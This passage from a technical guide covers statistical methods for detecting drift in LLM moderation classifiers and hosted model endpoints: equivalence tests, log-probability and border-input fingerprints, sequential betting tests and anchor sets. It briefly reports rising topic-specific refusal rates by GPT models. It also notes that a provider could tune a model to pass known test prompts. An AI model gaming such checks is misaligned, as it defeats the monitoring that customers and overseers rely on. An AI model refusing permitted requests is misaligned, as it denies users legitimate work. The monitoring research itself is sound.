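Reviewers' mistakes on posts where the versions agree don't affect the measured change in accuracy, because both versions gain or lose equally. Where the versions disagree, a wrong human label turns a negative flip into a positive one, or the reverse. If reviewers mislabel 10% of the 328 disputed posts at random, they will record about 239 negative flips and 89 positive ones instead of 258 and 70. The measured loss then falls from 188 correct labels to 150. In general, a random error rate of e makes the measured change 1 − 2e times the true change.

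Random mistakes by reviewers can therefore make a real change harder to detect, but they are unlikely to create the appearance of a change. A shared bias among reviewers is more dangerous. Disputed posts tend to be borderline, so if reviewers call most borderline posts violations, a classifier that flags more posts will seem to have improved.

Labelling mistakes distort the measured level of recall far more. Suppose 100 of 10,000 random posts are real violations, and reviewers wrongly label 1% of the innocent posts as violations too. This adds 99 innocent posts to the 100 real violations, and the classifier flags almost none of those 99. Measured recall is then about 45%, although true recall is 90%. It is worth having a second person check every anchor that the first reviewer marks as a violation.

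### Testing many slices

An overall rate can hide a change in one *slice*, such as a language or a topic. Ma and colleagues argue for testing slices because individual labels change too often and an overall average reveals too little. In simulations from *Who Drifted*, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild decline confined to one topic, while separate monitors for each topic did.

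But more tests produce more false alarms. If a team tests 20 slices at the 5% level and nothing has changed, it has a 64% chance of at least one significant result, assuming the tests are independent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.25%.

Two other methods are less strict. Suppose the three smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004 and 0.020, and the other 17 are above 0.05. Holm's method compares the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first failure. It counts only the first result as significant, because 0.004 is above 0.0026. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is designed to limit the share of false alarms among the slices it reports. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.0025, the second with 0.005, the third with 0.0075, and so on, so it counts the first two results as significant.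 Holm's method makes sense if any alarm would block an update, and Benjamini-Hochberg makes sense if an alarm only means someone will take a closer look.

The correction for multiple tests has to cover every slice the team examined. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, therefore applies it to all comparisons, including any that a user might leave out of a report. Gemma's greater strictness on the anchors (p ≈ 0.045) was no longer significant after Zhang and Yang corrected for 11 tests.

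Stricter thresholds need more items. With 20 slices and a threshold of 0.25%, detecting the rise from 0.5% to 0.7% takes about 11,200 innocent posts per slice, or 224,000 in all. Reviewers would still only have to label the disagreements, about 670 posts. If the team doesn't need to know which slice has changed, it can run one combined test. Kübler and colleagues found that pooling all the flips works best when a loss is spread across tasks, and that a test based on the largest standardised drop works best when only one task is affected. Testing the same anchors every day also multiplies the false alarms, which the section on monitoring covers.

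### Showing that a change is small enough

A classifier may have changed even if a test finds no significant change. Suppose an update changes none of the labels on 500 innocent posts. The update could still newly flag 0.6% of all innocent posts, or about 59,000 a day.

To show that a change is small, the team needs an *equivalence test*. It first sets the largest change it can tolerate, m. After running both versions, it calculates a 90% confidence interval for the change and checks whether the whole interval lies between −m and +m. This is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one to rule out a rise of m or more and one to rule out a fall of m or more.

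*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) advises setting the tolerance before seeing the data and basing it on a practical requirement instead of a round number. For a busy classifier, that requirement can come from the daily volume. Suppose the platform's reviewers could cope with 5,000 more wrong flags a day, which would add about 42 hours of work at the appeal rate and review time assumed earlier. Dividing 5,000 by 9.9 million innocent posts gives a tolerance of 0.05 percentage points.

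| 90% interval for the change in false positive rate (percentage points) | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| −0.02 to +0.04 | small enough |
| +0.01 to +0.03 | a real change, but small enough |
| +0.17 to +0.23 | too large |
| −0.10 to +0.30 | too few items to tell |

The third row is the result from the 100,000 posts above. The second row would count as a failure in an ordinary significance test, although the change is harmless by the platform's standard.

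Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives a formula for the number of items an equivalence test needs if the true change is zero. With a share d of items changing in correctness, it is

$$n = (1.64 + z)^2\,\frac{d}{m^2}$$

Singh uses z = 0.84, intending an 80% chance of success, but this gives each of the two one-sided tests an 80% chance of passing, and both pass only about 60% of the time. An 80% chance overall requires z = 1.28. If the versions disagree on 0.1% of innocent posts, a tolerance of 0.05 points then requires about 34,300 innocent posts, and reviewers would have to label about 34 of them. A tolerance of 1,000 extra missed violations a day, or one point of recall, requires about 2,600 violating posts if 3% of them change label. At the price *Who Drifted* gives for a strong model, about $0.0016 per call, running one version on all these posts would cost roughly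 $58. If the true change isn't zero, it uses up part of the tolerance, and the team would need more posts.

The team can sometimes skip the human labels. If two versions disagree on fewer than 0.05% of posts, accuracy can't have changed by more than 0.05 points, whichever version is right. Finding no disagreements in 6,000 random posts establishes with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.05%. In Balachandran's experiments, 56% of harmless updates passed such a check. A classifier with a noise floor of 1% could never pass it, because two runs of the same version already disagree on more than 0.05% of posts.

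People who claim that two models are equivalent rarely provide this kind of evidence. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model performed as well as the original, and none had a tolerance stated in advance. Singh also compared compressed models with their originals on 1,707 combinations of model and test. The two models had exactly the same accuracy in 145 of these, but they got different questions right in 128 of the 145.

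An equivalence test on an overall rate can also miss a large change in a small slice. Suppose 2% of the platform's innocent posts are in one language, and an update raises the false positive rate in that language from 0.5% to 2.5%. The overall rate rises by only 0.04 percentage points, which is within the tolerance, but people writing in that language now get five times as many wrong flags. The team has to set a separate tolerance for each slice it wants to protect, and each of those slices needs enough anchors of its own.

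## Detecting unannounced changes in a hosted model

An anchor set shows whether labels have changed, but a large one is expensive to run often. The set sized in the previous section would cost about $58 per run, or roughly half a million dollars a year if run hourly. Researchers have therefore developed cheaper tests that detect when the model behind a name has changed, so a team knows when to run the full comparison.

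### What a customer can see

A hosted model's reply usually includes the model's name, but the provider supplies that name and the customer has to trust it. Abraham and Bucknall looked at nine providers and found no way for an outsider to verify that the model being served is the one described in the provider's safety documents. The hosting company Replicate comes closest to offering this, because it identifies each deployment by a code computed from the deployment's contents.

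OpenAI's "fingerprint" field changes too often to be useful for detecting model changes. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, sent one fixed prompt to six OpenAI model names, four of them pinned versions, over two months and collected 69,600 fingerprints. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different values. The fingerprints reflect OpenAI's server configuration, and the study didn't test whether the replies changed with them. OpenAI has since marked the field as deprecated.

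### Log-probability tracking

Some providers return token probabilities with a reply if the customer asks for them. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use these to detect changes. They send the letter "x" and request one token in reply. The provider returns that token and the log-probabilities (logarithms of the probabilities) of the 5 to 20 most likely first tokens.

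These numbers vary slightly from request to request, mostly because of batching, so checking whether they are identical would cause constant false alarms. Chauvin and colleagues instead collect several replies from each of two periods and average each token's log-probability within each period. If a token is missing from one reply's list, they give it the lowest value on that list, since its true value can't be higher. With K tokens in all, and averages ā⁽¹⁾ and ā⁽²⁾ for the two periods, the test statistic is

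$$S = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left|\bar{a}_i^{(1)} - \bar{a}_i^{(2)}\right|$$

Suppose there are only two tokens. Their log-probabilities averaged −0.50 and −1.20 over ten requests last week, and −0.56 and −1.10 over ten requests today. The absolute differences are 0.06 and 0.10, so their mean, S, is 0.08. A permutation test shows whether that is unusually large. It shuffles the 20 replies into two random groups of ten, recalculates S, and repeats this many times. If 4 of 1,000 shuffles give an S of 0.08 or more, the p-value is 0.004.

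To test the method, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five small open models by training them a little further, deleting some of their weights or adding random noise to the weights. They scored each detection method by its AUC, on which guessing would score 0.5. The AUC is the probability that comparing the original with an altered model gives a larger statistic than comparing the original with itself.

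| Method | AUC | Cost of one year's hourly monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing (described below) | 0.670 | $146 |

The confidence intervals of the first two methods overlap, so log-probability tracking's clearest advantage is its lower cost. It was also better at detecting the smallest changes, such as a single step of further training. The $0.14 pays for one request an hour at GPT-4.1 prices. At that rate, collecting ten new replies takes ten hours.

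### Thirty-seven suspected changes

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints, each a single model served by a single provider, every hour for more than four months in 2025. They compared each run of 24 replies with the 24 before it, and flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Such a strict rule would miss small changes, and its false-alarm rate is unknown because nobody outside the providers knows when the models changed.

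Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Most of the endpoints served such models, but that doesn't fully explain the imbalance. OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure together had about 0.3 suspected changes per endpoint per year, while the other seven providers had about 1.1. Evidently, a hosting company may change how it serves a model even when the model's weights are public.

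No provider confirmed any of these changes. Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about the earlier cases. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

The method's main limitation is that most endpoints don't return log-probabilities. Only 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models, returned them. Providers can also restrict the cheap one-token requests the method uses. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter, though not through OpenAI's own API. A one-token reply also can't reveal a change that affects only later tokens, such as a tendency to stop reasoning sooner.

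### Methods that need only text

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare samples of ordinary replies. They collect about ten replies to each of 25 prompts from the endpoint, and the same number from a reference, which can be the published weights or the same endpoint at an earlier date. They measure the similarity of two replies to the same prompt by counting the positions at which the text matches. If P is the reference, Q is the endpoint and k̄ is the average similarity between replies, then

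$$\text{distance} = \bar{k}_{PP} + \bar{k}_{QQ} - 2\,\bar{k}_{PQ}$$

If both samples come from the same model, replies from different samples are as similar on average as replies within one sample, and the distance is close to zero. In simulations, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting changes such as coarser rounding of the weights or a hidden watermark in the text. It was much less likely to detect a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. In the summer of 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints as differing from Meta's published Llama weights.

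Borderline prompts make a much cheaper test possible. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for "border inputs", prompts for which two first tokens are almost tied. Since sampling at temperature T divides the gap m between the two tokens' scores by T, the sensitivity of the first token's probability p to a change in m is

$$\frac{dp}{dm} = \frac{p(1-p)}{T}$$

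At a temperature of 0.01, raising m from 0 to 0.01 increases the first token's probability from 50% to 73%. If m starts at 1, the same increase has no visible effect, because the first token is already chosen practically every time. As the temperature approaches zero, the sensitivity to m grows without limit at an exact tie and falls to zero everywhere else.

To find border inputs, Chauvin and colleagues send many one-token inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and keep those that produce more than one answer. They record 50 replies to each of five border inputs as a reference, and each later check takes three new replies per input. After even a small change to the model, the replies to a border input are usually all the same. An unchanged model with an exact tie between two tokens also gives three identical replies a quarter of the time, so identical replies to one input are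 weak evidence of a change. It would give identical replies to all five inputs in only about one in 1,000 checks.

On altered versions of nine models, this method reached an AUC of 0.9 at about $2.20 a year, compared with 0.88 at $67 a year for the best version of model equality testing. Chauvin and colleagues found border inputs on 78% of 131 deployed endpoints. The method fails on the rest, including two that hide the model's reasoning and so don't show its first token. After a change, the team also has to search for new border inputs, because the ties may now occur on different inputs.

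One study monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog corroborates one of them, in which the company redirected the name of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different, 14-billion-parameter model. This is good evidence that the method works, although Together AI had announced that change.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sends 800 short requests per check and compares the meaning of the replies with that of baseline replies. In December 2025, it flagged an endpoint at the hosting company Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. In controlled tests, the system detected a new model, different serving software or coarser rounding at the next check, but took 18 checks to detect a drop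 in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. At another host, DeepInfra, nearly every check triggered an alarm, which makes it hard to tell a change from constant instability.

Customers who buy access through a reseller may also want to check that they are getting the model they paid for. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, repeatedly ask a model to choose from a short list of options, such as letters, numbers or colours. Different models favour different choices, even when asked to choose at random. With five such questions and 250 requests, costing less than five cents, the test detected most swaps among 16 recent models, including swaps between models in the same family. The test requires a trusted source of the genuine model for comparison, and altered settings can trigger it even when the model is the same.

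| Method | What it needs | New requests per check | When it fails or weakens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | log-probabilities | 10 | the endpoint returns none, or only later tokens change |
| Model equality testing | text and a reference sample | 250 | the change is small |
| Border inputs | text | 15 | no near-ties turn up, or the first token is hidden |
| Finite-choice questions | text and a trusted source of the model | 250 | the settings differ from those of the trusted source |

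All of these methods depend on the provider handling test requests like any others. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that a provider who knows the test prompts could tune a new model to pass them. This risk matters more for catching a dishonest reseller than for noticing routine updates and accidents.

### Anthropic's three bugs

In a postmortem published in September 2025, Anthropic described unintended changes that its own tests had missed. The postmortem concerns response quality in general, not classification. The first of three bugs, the routing error mentioned earlier, began on August 5, when about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer inputs. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers raised the share, which peaked at 16% on August 31. Routing was also "sticky", so after one request went to the wrong server,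 the same user's later requests were likely to go there too.

The second bug occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, such as Thai characters in an English answer. The third came from a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results, only for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

Anthropic gives several reasons for its slow response. The first complaints looked like normal variation in user feedback. Its evaluations were noisy and didn't capture the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The bugs also overlapped and caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports didn't point to a single cause.

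A classifier that answers with one token may be more exposed to such faults, because it has no later tokens to correct the error. Anthropic also described an older fault, found in December 2024, that occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. If that happened to a comment with a 99% probability of "non-toxic", the classifier would label it "toxic", even though the comment was far from the decision boundary.

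The hourly tests described above would probably have missed the first bug in its early weeks. If 0.8% of traffic is affected and the 24 daily test requests are routed independently, there is an 82% chance that none of them reaches a faulty server on a given day. On a platform classifying 10 million posts a day, the same rate would affect 80,000 posts daily.

Anthropic published a comparable report in April 2026 about its programming tool, Claude Code. Besides the changes to reasoning effort and the system prompt mentioned earlier, it describes a bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for an hour. The system-prompt change had passed several weeks of internal testing, but when Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, removing one line of the prompt at a time, one evaluation showed a 3% drop. These changes never reached the API, so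 a test sent through it would not have detected them.

### Watching refusals instead of fingerprints

An outsider can also directly track the behaviour that matters. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 social issues. Every two weeks they asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and a DeepSeek model to repeat each page's text, and counted the refusals. Average refusal rates ranged from 1.2% for GPT-5 to 3.9% for GPT-4.1.

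Refusal rates for some topics changed much more than the average. Between August 18 and September 1, 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5's did not rise. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate for pages about abortion rose from 0% to 20%, although OpenAI had announced no change of policy on abortion. Dai and colleagues note that the two increases coincided with news about Gaza and a Texas abortion bill, but they acknowledge that any link is speculative.

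These percentages come from very few pages. Each topic had at most ten, so the jump on Israel came from four pages or fewer, and Dai and colleagues asked about each page only once per round. A single run can be misleading. When they ran some of the abortion prompts 100 times, GPT-4.1 refused a page called "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused that page in any regular round. The repeated runs show that GPT-4.1 was often refusing these pages by then, but there are no similar runs from August to show how much had changed. Dai and colleagues concluded that refusals on abortion had probably increased.

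The log-probability study also covered August 2025, and Chauvin and colleagues flagged no change at any of 19 OpenAI endpoints. GPT-4.1 was probably one of them, since the study includes a plot of two weeks of its log-probabilities from that month. The increase in refusals about Israel may have been noise. Alternatively, the strict rule may have missed a small change to the model, or OpenAI may have adjusted something that affects sensitive topics but not the reply to the letter "x".

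### When the model changes but the labels don't

A model can change detectably without changing any labels. In the earlier example of a uniform shift, moving every margin by 0.1 changed 0.2% of labels. A shift of 0.001 would change about 200 labels in 10 million, which few teams would need to act on. In one case that Chauvin and colleagues flagged, the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software splits text. Gao and colleagues found that the distance between two endpoints' replies explained only 39% of the variation in the gap between their accuracy scores on programming problems.

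Labels can also change while the model stays the same. A colleague may edit the classifier's instruction, or a product may add its own text before each item. A test that sends only "x" straight to the API doesn't include that text, so its result stays the same even if thousands of labels change. A team therefore needs to interpret the test together with the labels on its anchor set:

| | Anchor labels stable | Anchor labels changed |
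|---|---|---|
| **Model test stable** | no sign of a change | check the prompt, settings and filters, then whether the test missed a change in the model |
| **Model test changed** | probably a harmless change, if the anchor set is large enough | compare the two versions in full |

A team can narrow the gap by replacing the letter "x" with a few anchors that lie close to its own classifier's decision boundary, sent with the full instruction and through the same software as live items. These would work much like border inputs, and if the endpoint returns log-probabilities, the team can use them to calculate each anchor's margin. Chauvin and colleagues found that prompts of up to 33 tokens worked about as well as a single letter, though a full instruction with an item is usually longer. The test would also respond to changes in the team's own prompt, but a few anchors near the boundary can't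 show how many live labels have changed.

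## Monitoring a live classifier

### Why daily significance tests fail

A few anchors can show that a classifier has changed, but to learn how it treats today's posts, a team needs people to check a sample of its live labels. If the team uses these checks to test every day whether the error rate has risen, a false alarm is likely within a month even if nothing has changed. At the usual 5% level, each test then has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one in 30 independent daily tests is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%.

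Testing all the data gathered so far, instead of each day's alone, only delays a false alarm. Farran (2026) points out in *When Your Model Stops Working* that a test designed for a fixed sample will eventually raise a false alarm if a team keeps repeating it on an endless stream of data. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey in which 56% of more than 2,000 psychologists admitted a similar mistake, checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data.

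The Bonferroni correction doesn't solve the problem, because it divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, and a live monitor has no fixed number. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) adds that naive corrections are too conservative because they ignore the strong dependence between successive tests.

### Control charts and cumulative sums

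Suppose reviewers on the platform with 10 million posts a day label a random sample that includes 1,000 innocent posts each day. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, the classifier wrongly flags about 5 of them. A *control chart* raises an alarm when the day's count is more than three standard deviations above the average, which here means 12 or more. False alarms occur about once every six months. But if the rate rises to 0.7%, the average count rises only to 7, and the chart takes about 19 days on average to raise an alarm.

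A *cumulative-sum detector* (CUSUM) is faster because it carries evidence over from one day to the next. For each innocent post, the team divides the probability of the classifier's label at the new rate by its probability at the old rate. This likelihood ratio, L, is 0.007/0.005 = 1.4 for a wrong flag and 0.993/0.995 = 0.998 for a post that the classifier correctly left alone. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, give the running score as

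$$M_n = L_n \cdot \max(M_{n-1},\, 1)$$

A score below 1 counts as 1 at the next step, so a long quiet period doesn't delay a later alarm. With a threshold that gives false alarms as rarely as the control chart does, CUSUM detects the rise in about nine days. Choosing that threshold is difficult. Shin and colleagues note that many common methods need a good simulator or a long history of unchanged data.

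### A running bet against "nothing changed"

An *anytime-valid test* has a false-alarm guarantee that holds however often the team looks. One way to build it is to bet imaginary money against the claim that nothing has changed. The team starts with a wealth of 1. Before each audited innocent post, it chooses a stake λ, and afterwards it updates its wealth:

$$W_n = W_{n-1}\left[1 + \lambda_n (x_n - \mu_0)\right]$$

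Here xₙ is 1 if the classifier wrongly flagged the post and 0 otherwise, and μ₀ is the old false positive rate, 0.005. If the rate hasn't changed, xₙ averages μ₀, so the team can't make money on average, whatever it stakes. The team raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% test.

Ville's inequality implies that an unchanged classifier has at most a 5% chance of ever triggering this alarm. The bound holds because the game is fair. If gamblers who each staked 1 had a better than one-in-20 chance of reaching 20, they could stop there and, on average, take out more than they put in.

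Ramdas and colleagues explain that the best bet against a known alternative is the likelihood ratio. For a rise to 0.7%, the stake is 0.402, which multiplies the wealth by 1.4 for each wrong flag and by 0.998 for each correct label. Over a typical day with 1,000 innocent posts, the wealth falls by 27% at the old rate (5 wrong flags) and grows by 43% at the new rate (7 wrong flags).

### How long detection takes

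If p is the old rate and q the new one, the logarithm of the wealth grows on average by

$$g = q \ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

per post. Waudby-Smith, Sandoval and Jordan (2025), in *Universal Log-Optimality for General Classes of e-processes and Sequential Hypothesis Tests*, show that the expected wait is about ln(1/α)/g for small α, and that no other bet of this form can shorten it. In the example, g is 0.000357, so the team needs about 3.0/0.000357, or 8,400 labelled innocent posts. At 1,000 a day that takes over eight days, during which the classifier produces about 166,000 extra wrong flags.

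This delay applies when the team knows the new rate in advance. If it bets on 0.7% and the rate rises to 1%, the test needs about 2,200 posts, compared with 1,500 for the best bet. If the rate rises only to 0.55%, the bet loses money and will probably never raise an alarm. The team could instead use a method that sets the stake from the data. The guarantee that Waudby-Smith and colleagues quote for one such method allows a wait of up to about 24,000 posts in this example. If the team knows the smallest change worth catching, a fixed bet on that change is probably better.

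If the team doesn't want an alarm for every change, it can set μ₀ to the highest false positive rate it would tolerate, such as 0.55%, so that smaller rises count as "nothing changed". Catching a rise to 0.7% then takes about 15,800 posts, nearly twice as many as without this tolerance. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) likewise tests for an excessive loss of performance rather than for any change.

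The old rate is itself an estimate, with a standard error of about 0.07 percentage points if the team measured it on 10,000 innocent posts. If the team measured 0.5% when the true rate was 0.6%, its betting total would slowly grow even if the classifier had not changed, and would eventually trigger a false alarm. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, prove that such errors matter less as the baseline sample grows, and in their experiments 30 examples were enough. For an event as rare as a wrong flag, 30 would be far too few, since most samples of that size would contain none.

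A single bet also reacts slowly to a late change. Thirty quiet days would shrink the wealth to about 0.00007, and a rise after that would take about 35 days to catch. Shin and colleagues solve this by starting a new bet at every step and adding up the wealth of all of them. If Lₙ is now the factor for a whole day, the total is

$$M_n = L_n \cdot (M_{n-1} + 1)$$

An alarm threshold of 365 then guarantees an average of at least 365 days before a false alarm, and the team would catch the rise to 0.7% within about 17 days on average. This guarantee is weaker than before because an unchanged classifier will now eventually trigger an alarm, but that is usually acceptable for a monitor that runs for years.

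### Which live posts to audit

Few innocent posts are wrongly flagged, but a large share of flags are wrong. The update raises that share from 35.5% to 43.2%, and by the same formula a bet on it needs only about 235 labelled flags to raise an alarm. If the team labels 1,000 flags a day, the alarm would come in less than six hours, after fewer than 5,000 extra wrong flags.

However, this share also depends on prevalence. If prevalence fell from 1% to 0.72%, 43.2% of flags would be wrong even though the classifier hadn't changed. The daily number of flags distinguishes this case from drift, because it would fall to about 115,000 instead of rising to 160,300.

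Reviewers who see only flagged posts never see the violations the classifier misses. To catch a fall in recall from 90% to 75%, they would have to read about 3,700 unflagged posts. A team that can review 1,000 posts a day might therefore read 300 flagged and 700 unflagged posts and run a separate betting test on each group. If each test gets half of the 5% false-alarm allowance, the team would catch the running example's update in about a day and the fall in recall in about a week.

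### Did the stream change or the classifier?

An alarm from live data does not identify its cause. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several possibilities, including changes in the prompts, the model, the tools it uses and the policy on refusals. Yitao Li's *Who Drifted* offers a way to tell whether a product has got worse or the LLM judge that grades it has changed.

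Li's main monitor scores every answer with a cheap judge and a sample with a strong judge, then uses the scores in a betting test of the claim that quality is still acceptable. A second monitor checks the strong judge. After every fifth live item, the strong judge rescores one of 200 anchor items, and another betting test checks whether the gap between the judge's score and the frozen human score has changed. Changes in the product can't affect the anchors, so this test should detect a change only if the judge has changed.

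A changed judge also distorts the main monitor, which may raise its alarm first. Li therefore allows a waiting period, the *guard window*, before blaming the product:

| Alarms | Verdict |
|---|---|
| neither monitor | no drift |
| anchors first, or within the guard window after the main monitor | the judge changed |
| main monitor only, or anchors after the guard window | the product changed |

If both have changed, the verdict is still "judge", because nobody should trust the main alarm until the judge has a new baseline.

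Li tested this on ratings of AI assistants' answers and on ratings of summaries, using simulated streams of 1,200 items with a change after item 300. In one test, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, which mostly made the scores slightly more lenient. The anchors triggered an alarm in all 60 runs on the assistants' answers and in 50 of 60 runs on the summaries. On the assistants' answers, the alarm typically came about 500 items after the change, by which point 100 anchors had been rescored. With 50 anchors and one rescoring every 20 items, the change was detected in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

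The attribution rule did not attribute this version change to the product in any run, but that is weak evidence that the rule works, because the main monitor detects only falling scores and the new judge was more lenient. A stricter scoring prompt was a harder test. With a guard window of 50 items, the rule wrongly attributed the change to the product alone in 29 of 120 runs on the assistants' answers. Widening the window to 300 items reduced this to 10 of 120, and from 5 runs to none on the summaries. A wider window delays the conclusion that the product has changed but doesn't affect whether either monitor detects a change.

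Li also gave the same anchor scores to two older methods. One was a rolling z-test, which compares the latest scores with the baseline at the 5% level after every new score. The other was Page-Hinkley, a form of cumulative-sum detector, with thresholds set on 60 unchanged streams. Each cell gives the result for answers, then for summaries:

| Method | False alarms with no change | Version change detected | Stricter prompt detected |
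|---|---|---|---|
| Betting | 3%, 3% | 97%, 83% | 97%, 100% |
| Rolling z-test | 75%, 67% | 73%, 83% | 73%, 83% |
| Page-Hinkley | 8%, 3% | 8%, 40% | 65%, 100% |

On the assistants' answers, 16 of the rolling test's 60 alarms came before the change. The betting method's 97% is lower than the 60 of 60 reported above, probably because two of its alarms also came early.

These results are good evidence against the rolling test, but weaker evidence of how often the betting method would catch other updates. All 60 runs are random streams built around the same version change. Li also collected each judge's scores once and reused them, so an unchanged judge always gave an anchor the same score. Run-to-run noise would make a real change harder to detect.

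### Why pooling hides a change in one slice

The pooled monitor in *Who Drifted* missed a mild decline confined to one topic, creative writing. Separate bets for each topic caught it in about 70% of runs with the same number of strong-judge calls. Pooling mixes the few items that changed with many that didn't. Li's test also tolerated a fall of up to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The decline in one topic may have lowered the overall average by less than that, in which case no amount of data would have triggered an alarm.

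The effect is large on the invented platform too. In the earlier example, one language accounts for 2% of innocent posts, and its false positive rate rises from 0.5% to 2.5%. A pooled bet needs about 191,000 innocent posts to detect the rise, while a separate bet needs about 340 innocent posts in that language, even with a threshold of 1,000 to allow for 50 languages. A random sample of 17,000 innocent posts would contain about that many, and sampling each language separately could reach that number sooner.

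Li's anchors have the same weakness, because the anchor monitor pools all topics. A change in the judge that affected only programming questions could go undetected for a long time.

### A classifier watched by people

For a moderation classifier, the anchors work as in Li's design, except that the classifier takes the place of the judge and human reviewers take the place of the strong judge on live posts. The team bets separately on the error rate the reviewers find and on changes in the labels the classifier gives the anchors.

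| Live audit | Anchors | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| more errors | changed | the classifier changed |
| more errors | stable | the posts or the reviewers' standard changed |
| no more errors | changed | the classifier changed, but the live effect is small or not yet visible |

To separate the two explanations in the middle row, the team can add some old anchors to the reviewers' queue without marking them. If reviewers now label them differently than before, their standard has probably changed.

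Rescoring anchors should usually detect drift sooner than the live audit, because it needs no new human labels. Suppose an unchanged classifier newly flags 0.05% of innocent anchors on rescoring, and the updated one newly flags 0.25%. A bet on new flags then needs about 1,500 rescored anchors to detect the change. At the price Li gives for a strong model, that costs a little over $2, so the team could run the check every day. The live audit is still necessary, because anchor sets go out of date.

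### A weekly routine at Netflix

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a production routine at Netflix. A language model writes short explanations of why the service recommends a title, and LLM judges pass or fail each one on three essential criteria. During the experiments, the system produced hundreds of thousands of explanations a week.

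Each week, at least three people rate each of about 300 explanations. The sample always has the same mix of explanations that passed at once, passed after revision, or failed for good, and it favours newer titles, where problems are most likely. The team treats the majority label as correct and compares the judge and each rater with it.

An alert goes off if the judge scores more than two standard deviations below the average rater. For example, if three raters score 97%, 95% and 93%, the judge must score at least 91% to avoid an alert. If they score 99%, 95% and 91%, the threshold drops to 87% because the raters disagree more. The team applies this rule to the share of bad explanations the judge rejects, the share of good ones it passes, and how often it rejects bad ones for the right reason. The team also checks new titles separately.

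After an alert, a language model rewrites the judge's scoring instructions using the enlarged set of human ratings. A person must approve the new version before release, and Netflix keeps the old one so it can switch back. During a five-week test with tens of millions of members, no alert went off.

The moving bar is sensible for hard material, but a standard deviation from three raters is very imprecise. The sample is also small. If a judge is right 95% of the time, its score on 300 explanations varies by about 1.3 percentage points by chance. The quiet weeks are therefore evidence against a large failure, but they can't rule out a shift as small as the one in the running example.

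Kong and colleagues also suggest that a lasting fall in the share of explanations that pass at the first attempt is a sign that the writing model has got worse. A stricter judge would produce the same fall, so Netflix would need frozen anchors to tell which of the two had changed.

### When the model stays fixed but the standard moves

Netflix's reviewers found problems that the alerts missed. Some explanations compared stand-up specials that shared tags but came from very different cultural contexts. Others met every criterion but were still confusing. When such a pattern recurs, experts revise the guidelines and the team updates the judge to match. This update reflects a changed standard rather than drift, so raters have to relabel items whose frozen labels were made under the old guidelines.

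A fixed judge can also become less accurate when the incoming items change. Kleinkop and colleagues simulated this by abruptly changing the mix of human scores in a stream of shopping conversations, while several methods rewrote the judge's prompt as feedback arrived. By the end, every method in this test again beat the original prompt, but most did so by less than before the change.

The rewritten prompts could fit past data too closely. With one method, the judge's error just before the change was 54% lower than with the original prompt, but just after the change it was 8% higher. Rewriting the prompt when recent errors exceeded a limit worked better than rewriting it on a fixed schedule in most of the settings tested. But the experiment supplied perfect human feedback immediately, which a live team wouldn't have.

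Rewriting a prompt is a reasonable response to new kinds of item or a new policy, but doing it automatically after every alarm is risky. If the reviewers have become careless, for example, rewriting the prompt to match their decisions will make the classifier repeat their mistakes.

### Responding to an alarm

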